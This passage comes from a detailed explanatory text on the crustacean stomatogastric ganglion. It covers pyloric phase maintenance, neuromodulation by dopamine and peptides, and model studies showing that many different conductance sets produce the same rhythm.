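| Proportional duration: delay | 430 + 77 = 507 ms | 860 + 77 = 937 ms |
| Proportional duration: phase | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With a fixed duration, LP's phase halves when the period doubles. In a fast rhythm with a period of 500 milliseconds, the delay of 507 milliseconds would be longer than the whole cycle, and LP would not recover before the next inhibition began. With a proportional duration, the phase falls only slightly. (The phases in this example are later than in the crab's spontaneous rhythm, where Martinez and colleagues measured an average of 0.34.)

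Further dynamic-clamp experiments agreed with the formula. Martinez and colleagues gave LP triangular pulses of inhibition that lasted either 300 milliseconds or 30% of the period. In both cases, LP's phase fell as the period grew, but it fell much further with the 300-millisecond pulses.

Most of LP's phase maintenance therefore comes from its input, which lasts longer in slow rhythms because the PD burst does. When Martinez and colleagues measured LP's delay from the end of the PD burst instead of the start, LP maintained its phase little better than it would with a fixed delay. Phase maintenance thus depends largely on the kernel, whose bursts must lengthen with the period. The followers need to make up only the remaining difference, which in the example is the drop from 0.51 to 0.47.

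### Proposed mechanisms

Synaptic depression is the most studied mechanism. The kernel's synapses weaken during each burst and recover between bursts. A longer cycle gives them more time to recover, so the next inhibition is stronger and LP takes longer to escape from it. This delay raises LP's phase, as required, but the formula suggests the effect is small because the delay depends on the logarithm of ḡ. Doubling ḡ adds only 26 × ln 2, or 18 milliseconds. To bring the phase at 2,000 milliseconds back up to 0.51, ḡ would have to rise from 0.4 to about 7.6 microsiemens, and the highest value in the experiments was 0.8.

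**A later peak** would be more effective. In the same example, moving t_peak from 860 to 937 milliseconds would restore the phase completely. Martinez and colleagues calculated that the phase stays constant over the widest range of periods when the inhibition both strengthens and peaks later as the cycle lengthens. In earlier experiments on the real circuit, however, the peak moved to an earlier phase when the kernel slowed down. Martinez and colleagues think this may depend on what slows the rhythm. When they forced a PD neuron to follow different periods, LP's delay grew, but by less than the period did, so changing the kernel's speed alone does not seem to be enough to keep the phase fully constant.

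Slow currents in the follower neurons are another candidate. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* describes work on the spiny lobster suggesting that a conductance that changes over seconds to minutes could explain how PY neurons adjust their rebound to the period. The crab's LP neuron has a similar mechanism. A current this slow would in effect average over many cycles, giving the cell a measure of the rhythm's speed. Neither study identified the channel.

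O'Brien and colleagues propose coordinated tuning of several currents. They modeled AB, LP and PY with three voltage-dependent currents each, and varied the voltages at which a slow potassium current and the h-current are half switched on. Weakening the potassium current lengthens a burst, and weakening the h-current lengthens the silence between bursts. By shifting both voltages together, they kept each neuron active for about a third of the cycle while the period rose from 0.5 to 30 seconds. They could not maintain this pattern over that range with the settings of both followers, LP and PY, fixed. In three of the four versions of the circuit they built, changing two settings in AB and one in a single follower was enough.

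The model of O'Brien and colleagues shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence that crabs use it. They adapted their neuron from a model of the leech's heartbeat, running it 30 times faster, and their AB receives no feedback from LP. The model also lacks the fast A-current, the potassium current that experiments link to the h-current in pyloric neurons. The required precision rises steeply with the period. Lengthening the period from 0.5 to about 2 seconds, roughly the range of the living rhythm, takes a shift of about 5 millivolts for the potassium current and 0.1 millivolts for the h-current. Lengthening it from 14.4 to 30 seconds takes a shift of only 0.03 millivolts for the potassium current and 0.25 microvolts for the h-current, far finer than a living cell could plausibly control.

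These mechanisms are compatible, and the living circuit probably combines several. They are difficult to tell apart because many features of the inhibition change together. Anwar and colleagues used dynamic clamp to give LP 80 differently shaped pulses of inhibition at a constant period of one second, and measured how soon LP fired after each pulse ended. The features that correlated with period and phase across crabs had little effect on LP's timing when the experimenters changed them directly. The features that affected timing most varied least between animals. Correlations in spontaneous recordings therefore do not reliably show which mechanism maintains the phase.

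### From one cycle to the next

Phase maintenance holds on average but not in each individual cycle. In the recordings of Sanchez-Martin and colleagues, over stretches in which the rhythm did not drift, the gap between the LP burst and the next PD burst accounted for a median of 94% of the variation in cycle length. The PD burst, the LP burst and the pause between them each accounted for about 5% or less. So when a cycle runs long, most of the extra time falls in the part when PY fires. LP still starts at about its usual delay, which makes its phase slightly early in that cycle.

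The relationship lasted only one cycle in all 13 such stretches, with the length of each cycle explaining less than 30% of the variation in the next cycle's LP-to-PD gap. In 18 other stretches, where the rhythm was gradually speeding up or slowing down, this share stayed high over several cycles. A possible explanation comes from the study's computer model, in which the synaptic currents into PY fell to less than 0.5% of their peak before the next cycle and so had almost no effect on it, but a slow external current shifted neighboring cycles in the same direction.

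This does not rule out mechanisms that act over several cycles. The model's synapses do not include depression, which builds up over several cycles in real pyloric synapses. A synapse that averages over many bursts could help set the typical delay even if any one cycle had little effect on it.

### The gastric mill works differently

The gastric mill rhythm has no cell like AB to drive it. According to the University of Hawaii overview, its motor neurons form two partly independent groups, one for the side teeth and one for the middle tooth, and within each group the neurons for opposite movements take turns firing. This alternation arises largely from mutual inhibition. Marder (2005) notes that two neurons that inhibit each other can burst in turn even if neither can burst alone. This arrangement is called a half-center oscillator, and the leech's heartbeat relies on the same principle.

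In the crab, the central pair consists of the LG neuron, which closes the side teeth, and interneuron 1 (Int1), which is active while they open. The pair also needs input from outside the ganglion, and the best-known source is modulatory commissural neuron 1 (MCN1), whose cell body lies in a commissural ganglion. A cycle runs as follows:

1. Int1 fires and keeps LG silent. Meanwhile, MCN1 releases transmitters that slowly raise LG's voltage.
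2. After several seconds, LG escapes from the inhibition and fires. It silences Int1 and also stops the endings of MCN1 from releasing transmitter.
3. The slow excitation in LG fades, although an electrical synapse from MCN1 continues to support its burst for a time.
4. LG falls silent, Int1 resumes firing and MCN1 begins to release transmitter again.

The slow rise and decay of the excitation from MCN1 help to explain why a cycle of the gastric mill rhythm lasts many times longer than a pyloric cycle. The gastric mill rhythm is often absent from isolated preparations because the inputs that start it are usually inactive unless stimulated, whereas the inputs that support the pyloric rhythm are active most of the time.

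### What the account leaves free

This account of the pyloric cycle explains why the neurons fire in a fixed order, why LP stops bursting in picrotoxin while PD does not, and why the rhythm continues but becomes less regular without LP's feedback. These explanations rest on comparisons, such as "PY has more A-current than LP" or "acetylcholine acts more slowly than glutamate." They leave out how much A-current or h-current a particular LP neuron has, how much of its inhibition comes from AB, how quickly the synapses recover from depression, and how large the modulator-activated current in AB is.

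Very different synaptic strengths can produce the same sequence of bursts. In one version of the circuit that O'Brien and colleagues built, LP and PY would both be silent if isolated. The maximal conductance in that version is 50 nanosiemens for the synapse from LP to PY and 1 nanosiemens for the synapse from PY to LP. In another version, LP and PY would both fire continuously if isolated, and the conductances are 0 from LP to PY and 50 nanosiemens from PY to LP. Both versions produce bursts in the order AB, LP, PY, each lasting about a third of the cycle, at periods from 0.5 to 30 seconds.

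## How neuromodulators change the output of a fixed wiring diagram

A single set of connections can also produce several rhythms. Neuromodulators alter both the synapses and the currents through each neuron's ion channels, so the output of the stomatogastric ganglion (STG) at any moment depends on which neuromodulators are reaching it.

### Removing the modulators

Fibers from the other ganglia reach the STG through a single nerve, the stomatogastric nerve. Cutting or blocking this nerve, called decentralization, removes the modulatory input but leaves every connection among the STG's own neurons intact. In 1979 David Russell reported that reversibly blocking the nerve in the spiny lobster stopped the gastric mill rhythm and slowed the pyloric rhythm within minutes.

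Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal*, decentralized 115 preparations from the Jonah crab. Thirty minutes later, the mean frequency of the pyloric rhythm had fallen from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second. Every preparation slowed, but only nine stopped. Earlier papers had given the impression that decentralization usually silences the crab's pyloric rhythm. Hamood and colleagues attribute that impression to physiologists' tendency to publish recordings from silent or very slow preparations, where an excitatory modulator has a more visible effect.

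Decentralization also changed the phases. Before the cut, the phase at which LP began to fire had almost no correlation with the rhythm's frequency across preparations (0.06). Afterwards the correlation was 0.83, with LP starting to fire earlier in the cycle in slower preparations. This would be expected if LP's delay no longer grew in proportion to the period, so phase maintenance may depend partly on modulators. However, few intact preparations run as slowly as a typical decentralized one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of losing modulators from that of a slower rhythm.

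The same operation has a different effect in the American lobster. According to *Mutual Suppression of Proximal and Distal Axonal Spike Initiation*, the follower neurons fall silent, while AB and PD keep bursting but slow from 0.4 to 1 cycles per second to about 0.1 to 0.4. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the crab's rhythm largely recovers over the following day, but Hamood and colleagues found no recovery.

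Decentralization shows that the STG needs input, but it removes dozens of signals at once, including the fast synaptic signals from some of the incoming fibers. Physiologists therefore add modulators back one at a time to find out what each one does.

### From release to rhythm

More than 30 substances modulate the pyloric circuit, according to *Tonic 5nM DA Stabilizes Neuronal Output*. Some arrive in the blood as hormones. Others come from projection neurons, whose cell bodies lie in the esophageal and commissural ganglia and whose axons run down the stomatogastric nerve. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* notes that many projection neurons are active without stimulation. This is why the rhythm runs at a normal pace in a dish as long as the nerve is intact.

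Dopamine reaches the ganglion both from projection neurons and through the blood. Dopamine released by projection neurons spreads through the tissue instead of crossing a single synapse. Neuron branches near a release site are briefly exposed to micromolar concentrations, while the rest of the ganglion has a steady background in the nanomolar range. In lobster preparations, micromolar dopamine immediately sped up the pyloric rhythm and made the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fire earlier in the cycle. Nanomolar dopamine had no immediate effect.

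The released modulator binds to receptors on some of the neurons. These receptors are usually not channels themselves. Harris-Warrick and Johnson (2010) explain in *Checks and Balances in Neuromodulation* that the receptors set off chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which can alter several kinds of ion channel at once, as well as other receptors and enzymes. In the voltage equation, a modulator can change the maximal conductance of a current or shift the voltages at which its gates open. It can also change how much transmitter a synapse releases, or how strongly the receiving cell responds.

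When a modulator alters a neuron's currents, it changes when that neuron fires, which changes the timing or strength of the inhibition that other cells receive from it. A modulator can therefore change the firing of a neuron that has no receptor for it.

### Six modulators, one current

Marder's laboratory measured the effects of six excitatory modulators on single neurons of the Jonah crab. Five were peptides, or short chains of amino acids: proctolin, CabTRP Ia, CCAP, RPCH and TNRNFLRFamide. The sixth was pilocarpine, a drug that mimics acetylcholine at its muscarinic receptors. Each can start the pyloric rhythm in a silent preparation.

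The experimenters used voltage clamp, a method in which an amplifier holds a neuron at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. They swept the voltage from −90 to 0 millivolts in 1.2 seconds, first without the modulator and then with it. They then subtracted the first measurement from the second to find the current the modulator had added.

All six modulators added an inward current with the same dependence on voltage. In LP, this current was largest between about −50 and −40 millivolts. It was smaller at more negative voltages because calcium ions outside the cell block the channels there. Such a current strengthens bursts because it grows as the cell's voltage rises from its lowest point, which pushes the voltage up further. It shrinks when inhibition pulls the voltage down, so it opposes the inhibition only weakly.

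Two further tests suggested that the modulators open the same channels. Lowering the calcium outside the cell removed the block for all six. Once CabTRP Ia had nearly saturated LP's response, a puff of proctolin added almost no current, and the result was the same when proctolin came first. The experimenters tried only this pair, in three experiments for each order. The result could also arise if the two receptors shared a limited supply of an intracellular messenger, but together with the matching voltage curves it makes a shared channel likely. Researchers call the current the modulator-activated inward current.

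The modulators differ in which cells they affect. LP responded to all six, while the ventricular dilator (VD) neuron responded to four but never to CCAP or RPCH, presumably because it lacks receptors for them.

To test whether these differences explain the different rhythms, the laboratory compared proctolin with CCAP. Both act on LP and the inferior cardiac (IC) neuron, but proctolin also acts on PD, PY and VD. With only CCAP in the dish, the experimenters used dynamic clamp to add an artificial version of the current to PD and PY, and the rhythm became statistically similar to the one proctolin produces. This is good evidence that it matters which cells a modulator acts on, because the experimenters changed the targets directly.

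However, the targets and the shared current do not fully explain how modulators change the circuit's output. The same laboratory later activated decentralized preparations with modulators and then added tetrodotoxin, which abolishes spikes, so any remaining rhythm had to rely on graded transmitter release. The table combines these results with the earlier ones from LP and VD.

| Modulator | Adds the current in LP | Adds the current in VD | Preparations still alternating without spikes |
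|---|---|---|---|
| Muscarinic drugs | Yes | Yes | 21 of 21 |
| CabTRP Ia | Yes | Yes | 13 of 14 |
| RPCH | Yes | No | 19 of 30, in slower and more varied patterns |
| Proctolin | Yes | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| TNRNFLRFamide | Yes | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| CCAP | Yes | No | 0 of 7 |

Proctolin and CabTRP Ia add the same current in both LP and VD, yet the rhythm almost always continued without spikes in CabTRP Ia and never did in proctolin. The two peptides must therefore differ in their effects on other cells or synapses, or in additional currents. This difference isn't apparent when the neurons can spike, because both peptides then make PD, LP and PY burst in the usual order.

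*Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* reports that the current proctolin adds in LP is larger while the voltage is rising than while it is falling, and that its size depends on how fast the voltage rises. This indicates that proctolin adds a transient current as well as the persistent one. LP's voltage rises at different rates in fast and slow rhythms, so the same dose of proctolin can add different amounts of current in each.

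*Modulation by neuropeptides with overlapping targets* compared proctolin, CCAP and RPCH in crab preparations that had lost their natural modulators. None of the three peptides restored the original frequency on its own.

### Dopamine's effects on each cell

The peptides add a similar current to different sets of cells, whereas dopamine acts on nearly every neuron in the pyloric circuit but changes different currents in each. Ronald Harris-Warrick's laboratory at Cornell University identified these effects in the spiny lobster *Panulirus interruptus*, whose pyloric circuit has 14 neurons. The researchers isolated neurons of each type from their synaptic input, added dopamine and measured the currents under voltage clamp.

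| Neuron | Main changes in its currents | Effect on its firing |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Smaller A-current and calcium current; calcium released from stores inside the cell | Stronger bursting |
| PD | Changes in two potassium currents | Fewer spikes, and a later burst than AB's |
| LP | Smaller A-current, larger h-current | Earlier start |
| PY | Smaller A-current | Earlier start and, in most PY neurons, faster spiking |
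| VD | Smaller calcium current, often a larger A-current, larger h-current | Usually silent |

The evidence is most complete for PY. Hartline's 1979 simulations suggested that the size of the A-current could set how quickly a neuron rebounds from inhibition. Harris-Warrick, Coniglio and colleagues tested this idea in isolated PY neurons in *Dopamine modulation of transient potassium current evokes phase shifts* (1995). When they lowered a neuron's voltage and then released it, it recovered faster in dopamine. Voltage clamp showed that dopamine reduced the slower part of the A-current and shifted its activation to more positive voltages. A drug that blocks the A-current had the same effect on the neuron as dopamine, and adding dopamine after the drug had no further effect. When they made the measured changes in a model PY neuron, its activity changed appropriately.

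LP also starts earlier, mainly because its A-current shrinks. *Activation of high and low affinity dopamine receptors generates a closed loop* traces this to the only one of the two main dopamine receptor families that LP carries. By contrast, Kloppenburg, Levini and Harris-Warrick (1999), in *Dopamine modulates two potassium currents and inhibits the intrinsic firing properties*, found that dopamine inhibits PD and delays its burst relative to AB's, even though a strong electrical synapse joins the two cells.

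These direct effects then interact through the synapses. Dopamine makes the PY neurons fire earlier and strengthens the synapses through which they end LP's burst, so LP's burst, which already starts earlier, also ends earlier. Johnson, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine modulation of phasing of activity in a rhythmic motor network*, point out that PY's timing depends on both its rebound and input from LP, and that their relative importance could vary with the modulator present.

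A change in a synapse's strength can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the rhythm. Harris-Warrick and Johnson give two examples involving the synapse from LP onto PD, which provides LP's feedback to the pacemaker kernel. Experimenters measured this synapse's influence by silencing LP and recording how much the rhythm's frequency changed.

Dopamine causes LP to lose its control over the frequency, even though it strengthens LP's inhibitory synapse onto the pacemaker kernel. Inhibition can advance or delay the kernel's next burst, depending on when it arrives, and at one point in the cycle it has no effect. Dopamine shifts LP's burst to about that point, when the kernel's voltage is already at its lowest.

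Serotonin weakens both LP and its synapse onto PD, yet silencing LP speeds up the rhythm more with serotonin than without it. Serotonin also weakens PY's inhibition of LP, so LP fires for longer and its inhibition, though weaker, delays the kernel's next burst more. In both cases, the timing of the inhibition mattered more than its strength, and the effect was partly due to a change at a different synapse.

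Dopamine can have opposing effects even on a single connection. It increases transmitter release from LP but reduces PD's response to that transmitter. It also strengthens LP's graded release while weakening the release triggered by spikes. PY neurons contact other cells through many small swellings, where calcium entry triggers transmitter release. In microscopy measurements, dopamine increased calcium entry in about 40% of the swellings, did not change it in 40% and reduced it in 20%. Calcium entry sometimes increased in one swelling while decreasing in another on the same neuron.

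Harris-Warrick and Johnson suggest that these opposing effects prevent modulators from pushing the circuit so far that it stops working. In PY, for example, dopamine also increases a potassium current that is active only during spikes, which should limit how fast the cell can fire. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is that opposing effects are common. A direct test would be to remove one effect of a pair and check whether the rhythm fails.

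Dopamine can make the circuit fail. When Marder's laboratory applied a high concentration to five decentralized preparations from the Jonah crab, the PD and LP neurons in four of them fired continuously and then fell silent within minutes. In the spiny lobster, dopamine strongly activates the pyloric rhythm, although the main pyloric connections are much the same in both species.

### Neurons that change circuits

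Modulators can also change which rhythm a neuron belongs to. In the early 1990s, James Weimann, Marder and colleagues found that many neurons in the crab's STG fire in time with the pyloric rhythm under some conditions and with the gastric mill rhythm under others. These neurons could also influence the timing of the rhythm they joined. Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, count 22 of the crab's 26 STG neurons as members of the pyloric circuit, the gastric mill circuit or both.

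In the crab, the two lateral posterior gastric (LPG) neurons normally fire only with the pyloric rhythm. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* reports that the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide starts a form of the gastric mill rhythm in which LPG keeps its fast pyloric bursts and adds slow bursts in time with that rhythm. Pyloric cycles become shorter during LPG's slow bursts and longer while the IC neuron fires, either alone or with the lateral gastric (LG) neuron. In 2021 Savanna-Rae Fahoum and Dawn Blitz traced LPG's slow bursts to changes in the neuron's own membrane properties, so LPG did not need new or stronger synapses to join the gastric mill circuit.

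Neuromodulators can also merge whole circuits. In 1990 Patsy Dickinson, Marder and colleagues reported that the peptide RPCH joined the spiny lobster's gastric mill rhythm and the slow rhythm of its cardiac sac, the front part of the stomach, into a single rhythm. RPCH did this by strengthening synapses between the two networks.

A year later, Pierre Meyrand, John Simmers and Maurice Moulins described a larger reorganization in the European lobster. When a pair of modulatory cells called the pyloric suppressor neurons fired, the separate rhythms of the esophagus, gastric mill and pylorus broke down, and neurons from all three networks took part in a single new rhythm, which Meyrand and colleagues linked to swallowing. Terms such as "pyloric circuit" describe how neurons behave under particular chemical conditions, so someone with only the anatomical connections could not confidently draw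 the boundaries between circuits.

### Projection neurons and feeding

A peptide added to the dish reaches every receptor at the same concentration, whereas projection neurons release modulators at particular places and usually release several together. In 1999 Blitz, Nusbaum and colleagues compared three types of crab projection neuron that all contain proctolin and found that each type produced a different motor pattern. Even a complete list of the cells with proctolin receptors would therefore not be enough to predict the effect of a neuron that releases proctolin.

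Sensory input partly determines which projection neurons are active. Touch-sensitive cells in the crab's stomach, the ventral cardiac neurons, activate MCN1 and another projection neuron, which together start one form of the gastric mill rhythm. A different projection neuron, MCN5, contains the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide and drives the form of the rhythm that this peptide produces. In that form, the IC neuron's bursts last more than a second, compared with about a quarter of a second in other forms, and the pyloric rhythm pauses during these bursts.

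Fickling and colleagues studied how hormones in the blood affect this second form. They drew blood from crabs an hour after feeding them 3 to 5 grams of fish, and from crabs that had not eaten for at least a day. They then bathed isolated STGs for 15 minutes in 1 micromolar Gly¹-SIFamide, dissolved in saline, in blood from unfed crabs or in blood from fed crabs. This concentration was low enough that the rhythm would not always appear.

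In saline, the peptide started the gastric mill rhythm only occasionally. It did so more often in blood from unfed crabs, and most often in blood from fed crabs. Blood without the added peptide never started the rhythm. Raising the concentration in saline tenfold had about the same effect as dissolving the original dose in blood from unfed crabs. Mass spectrometry detected no member of the peptide's family in either kind of blood, so other hormones in the blood probably make the STG more sensitive to the peptide.

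The experiment did not identify those hormones. Blood from fed crabs might contain more of a hormone that strengthens the peptide's effect, less of one that opposes it, or both. The peptide also started the rhythm less often if the STG had already received it in blood, or at the higher dose in saline, even though experimenters had rinsed the ganglion for at least an hour between applications.

In earlier experiments, hormones in the blood of fed crabs also changed the form of the rhythm that the touch-sensitive cells start. Blood from unfed crabs did not change that rhythm, though it strengthened the response to Gly¹-SIFamide. The effect of a hormone mixture thus depends on which modulators have already configured the circuit.

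### When changing one neuron matters

Every result so far involves changes in many cells or synapses, so it is hard to tell when a change in one neuron will alter the whole rhythm. *Modulation of a Single Neuron Has State-Dependent Actions on Circuit Dynamics* (Gutierrez and Marder, 2014) uses the five-cell model that Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder had built to study this question.

The model contains two half-center oscillators, a fast pair of neurons and a slow pair. A fifth neuron, the hub, has an electrical synapse with one member of each pair and receives inhibition from the other. On its own, the hub oscillates at a frequency between those of the two pairs, so it can join either pair's rhythm.

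Gutierrez and Marder simulated 3,600 isolated neurons with different maximal conductances for calcium, potassium and the h-current. They selected those close to the hub's frequency, searched nearby conductance values for closer matches, and found 143 versions of the hub. All oscillated within 0.01 of 0.57 cycles per second, but they varied widely in other ways, with some above threshold for only 4% of each cycle and others for 53%.

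They then put each version into two circuits with identical wiring and identical fast and slow neurons. The circuits differed only in the strength of the hub's synapses:

- With inhibition of 6 nanosiemens and electrical synapses of 2, almost every version produced the same pattern. The hub fired with the slow pair while the fast pair kept its own rhythm.
- With inhibition of 2 nanosiemens and electrical synapses of 6, the pattern depended on the hub. Some versions joined the slow pair and some the fast pair. Others brought all five neurons to one frequency, or all but one, and a few circuits were too irregular to classify.

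A modulator that changed the hub's conductances would therefore have little effect on the pattern in the first circuit but could transform it in the second. Modulators can also change the synaptic strengths that distinguish the two cases. Gutierrez and Marder conclude that modulators can determine whether a wiring diagram is enough to describe what a circuit does.

Weak electrical coupling alone did not protect the circuit. Raising the conductance of the electrical synapses from 2 to 4 nanosiemens left the pattern stable, but lowering it to 0.5 made the pattern variable again. A researcher who tested only two or three strengths could easily infer the wrong general rule.

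The model's neurons produce slow waves without spikes, its synapses act instantly, and its modulation changes just one cell, which a real modulator would rarely do. Gutierrez and Marder also defined patterns by which neurons shared a frequency, so circuits classed as having the same pattern could still run at different speeds. These simplifications limit what the model can predict about a crab. They matter less for showing that wiring alone does not determine sensitivity, because that requires only one example of two circuits with the same wiring and different sensitivity.

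### What a predictive map would include

To predict the STG's output, a map would need to include the maximal conductances and gating properties of each neuron and the strength and time course of each synapse, with graded and spike-triggered release measured separately. It would also need a receptor table showing which cells respond to each modulator, which currents and synapses change, and by how much. Some entries would have to describe parts of cells rather than whole cells, because swellings on one PY neuron can respond to dopamine in opposite ways.

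All of this would describe only the circuit's possible outputs. Predicting its next output also requires knowing its current chemical state: which projection neurons are active, where they release their modulators, which hormones are in the blood, and what the ganglion has recently been exposed to. Even if each of 30 modulators could only be present or absent, they would allow about a billion combinations, and actual concentrations vary continuously.

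When several peptides converge on the same current, a model can include only the total amount of that current in each cell. This simplification can fail, though, because the tetrodotoxin experiments show that peptides that share a current can produce rhythms with different mechanisms.

A receptor table would also show only how a modulator changes each part of a circuit, and the same change can affect different circuits differently. In the five-cell model, someone who knew that a modulator had doubled the hub's h-current would still need to measure the synapses around the hub to predict whether the rhythm would change.

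## Computer models in which different parameters give the same rhythm

A complete list of the maximal conductances in one crab's pyloric circuit would describe one circuit that produces the rhythm. Other combinations of conductances might produce it equally well, and the averages from several crabs might not produce it at all. Because it is hard to measure more than a few conductances in the same animal, researchers have studied this problem largely in conductance-based models, which apply the voltage equation to each cell. In these models, they can set every value and see what the circuit does.

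### Degeneracy and redundancy

Many different sets of conductances can produce the same pattern of activity in a model. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) uses "degeneracy" as a neutral term for this many-to-one mapping from parameters to output. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, in which several codons (the three-letter units of a gene) can specify the same amino acid.

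Engineers use "redundancy" to mean having spare copies. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars. Either boat can keep moving if one means of propulsion fails, but bad fuel would stop both engines, whereas the oars would still work in a calm.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) distinguishes degenerate parts from redundant ones by whether they ever behave differently. Redundant parts are interchangeable in every situation, so whatever disables one disables the others. Degenerate parts are equivalent only with respect to a particular output and must behave differently under some conditions. Whether two circuits count as equivalent therefore depends on what the researcher measures. For example, two spinal circuits that bend a joint by 43° and 47° are equivalent if only the rough size of the movement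 matters, but they may not be if the timing of the motor neurons' firing matters too.

Counting solutions cannot show whether they are interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat say that to establish degeneracy in the strict sense, a researcher must find several solutions, describe how each works internally, and test them in conditions they were not selected for. Most papers on the STG use the word more loosely, for any case in which different parameters give similar activity. The models below are good evidence of degeneracy in the loose sense, but the strict sense also requires tests under changed conditions, such as heat.

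### When the average fails

When many different sets of parameters produce the same rhythm, averaging measurements from several animals can give a set that does not. In an invented example, a cell has two conductances and works only when their product is about 10. Cells with conductances of 1 and 10, or 10 and 1, both work. Averaging them gives 5.5 and 5.5, whose product is about 30, so the average cell fails even though every measurement was perfect.

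Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same problem in a model of a single STG neuron. They built 2,000 versions by choosing the maximal conductances of five currents at random. They treated the 164 versions that produced bursts with exactly one spike as if they were the same identified neuron from 164 animals. They then built a model neuron from the group's average conductances, and it fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

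The table shows the two conductances that mattered most, in millisiemens per square centimeter of membrane. The delayed-rectifier potassium current brings the voltage back down after a spike.

| Model neuron | Sodium | Delayed-rectifier potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

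A second spike needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. A neuron with too little of either fires only once. On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons therefore form an L, with one arm along each axis. Averaging neurons that have too little sodium conductance with neurons that have too little potassium conductance gives a neuron with enough of both, which falls outside the L.

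The usual statistics did not reveal this L-shaped pattern. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more model neurons from the region within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances, and only 28% of them fired one spike per burst. The distribution of each conductance on its own did not split into two groups, and the L appeared only when they plotted the two conductances together. A physiologist who measured sodium currents in one set of animals and potassium currents in another would learn that both tend to be low but would miss the relationship between them.

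Averaging sometimes works. In the same model, averaging the neurons that fired two spikes per burst produced a neuron that also fired two, and the same held for the groups with more spikes. The average works when it falls inside the region of parameter values that the working neurons occupy, but researchers usually don't know the shape of that region beforehand. Golowasch and colleagues suspect that when modelers adjust measured values by hand until a model behaves properly, they are sometimes correcting for a failure of averaging rather than for measurement errors.

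Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, extends the warning to other kinds of data. If averaged brain-imaging results show two active areas, some people may be using only the first area and others only the second. Sorting the people into those two groups would solve the problem. The one-spike neurons are harder to deal with because they form a single, bent group that sorting by one conductance would not separate.

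### Twenty million pyloric circuits

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder studied how much the parameters of the whole pyloric circuit can vary while it still produces its rhythm. They simulated every combination of a fixed set of model neurons and synapses, instead of tuning a single model until it worked, and counted how many combinations produced the rhythm.

The model circuit had three cells, one each for the pacemaker kernel, the LP neuron and the PY neurons. Of its seven synapses, four ran from the kernel (a fast and a slow one onto each of the other two cells), two from LP (onto the kernel and PY) and one from PY to LP. Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and those onto PY could also have a strength of 1. A synapse with strength 0 is absent, while one with strength 100 can hold the receiving cell close to the synapse's reversal potential.

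| Part of the circuit | How many | Options for each |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel neuron | 1 | 5 |
| LP neuron | 1 | 5 |
| PY neuron | 1 | 6 |
| Synapses onto the kernel or LP | 4 | 5 |
| Synapses onto PY | 3 | 6 |

Six of the choices have five options each and four have six, which gives 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits. Simulating them took several months on a computer cluster.

The 16 model neurons came from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million, each with its own set of maximal conductances. Prinz and colleagues chose kernel neurons that burst on their own every one to two seconds, as the real kernel does. The followers had to be silent or fire slowly when isolated, and to rebound with a burst after inhibition. LP neurons had to rebound within 250 milliseconds of a weak inhibitory input, and PY neurons after 300 to 500 milliseconds. Within each type, they picked versions that were as different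 from one another as possible.

The simulated circuits went through two tests. A circuit counted as "pyloric-like" if its bursts came in the right order in every cycle. The kernel had to finish before LP started, and LP had to start before PY started and stop before PY stopped. Of all the circuits, 4,047,375, or 20%, passed this test. The second, stricter test used 15 features of the rhythm, including its period, the lengths of the bursts, the gaps between them and their phases. Each feature had to lie within two standard deviations of its mean in recordings from 99 American lobsters. This left 452,516 "pyloric" circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

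The circuits that passed varied widely. All 150 combinations of the three neurons could produce a pyloric rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to 100 nanosiemens. Prinz and colleagues showed two circuits whose voltage traces looked almost the same, although every conductance they plotted differed at least threefold between them.

In some of the failed circuits, one cell fired continuously while the others were silent. In others, the cells burst irregularly, PY skipped every second cycle, or PY fired before LP. Changing either the synapses alone or the neurons alone could cause any of these failures. Knowing all seven synaptic strengths exactly is therefore not enough to predict the rhythm.

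### How similar is "the same rhythm"?

The strict test still allowed the rhythms to vary considerably, because the period differs by about a factor of two among real lobsters. Perhaps the parameters varied so widely only because the rhythms did.

Prinz and colleagues checked this by choosing three pyloric circuits, one each with a short, medium and long period. For each, they collected all the pyloric circuits that differed from it by less than 10% in each of the 15 features. They found 534 matches for the fast circuit, 633 for the medium one and 207 for the slow one. Every version of LP and PY appeared in all three groups, and most synapses still covered the full range of strengths.

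The kernel was more restricted. The fast, medium and slow groups used different versions of it, which suggests that the kernel's speed largely sets the speed of the circuit. This agrees with the experiments in which AB kept bursting after physiologists isolated it.

The synapse from LP to PY was the clear exception to the wide ranges. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the pyloric circuits and never stronger than 30. A likely reason is that in the lobster, PY usually starts to fire about 60 milliseconds before LP stops, and a strong synapse from LP would keep PY silent until the LP burst ended. This synapse is also weak in the living circuit. The limit may not apply to every model. One of O'Brien and colleagues' circuits had a strong LP-to-PY synapse, but it used a different neuron design and its rhythm did not have to match 15 features of a lobster's.

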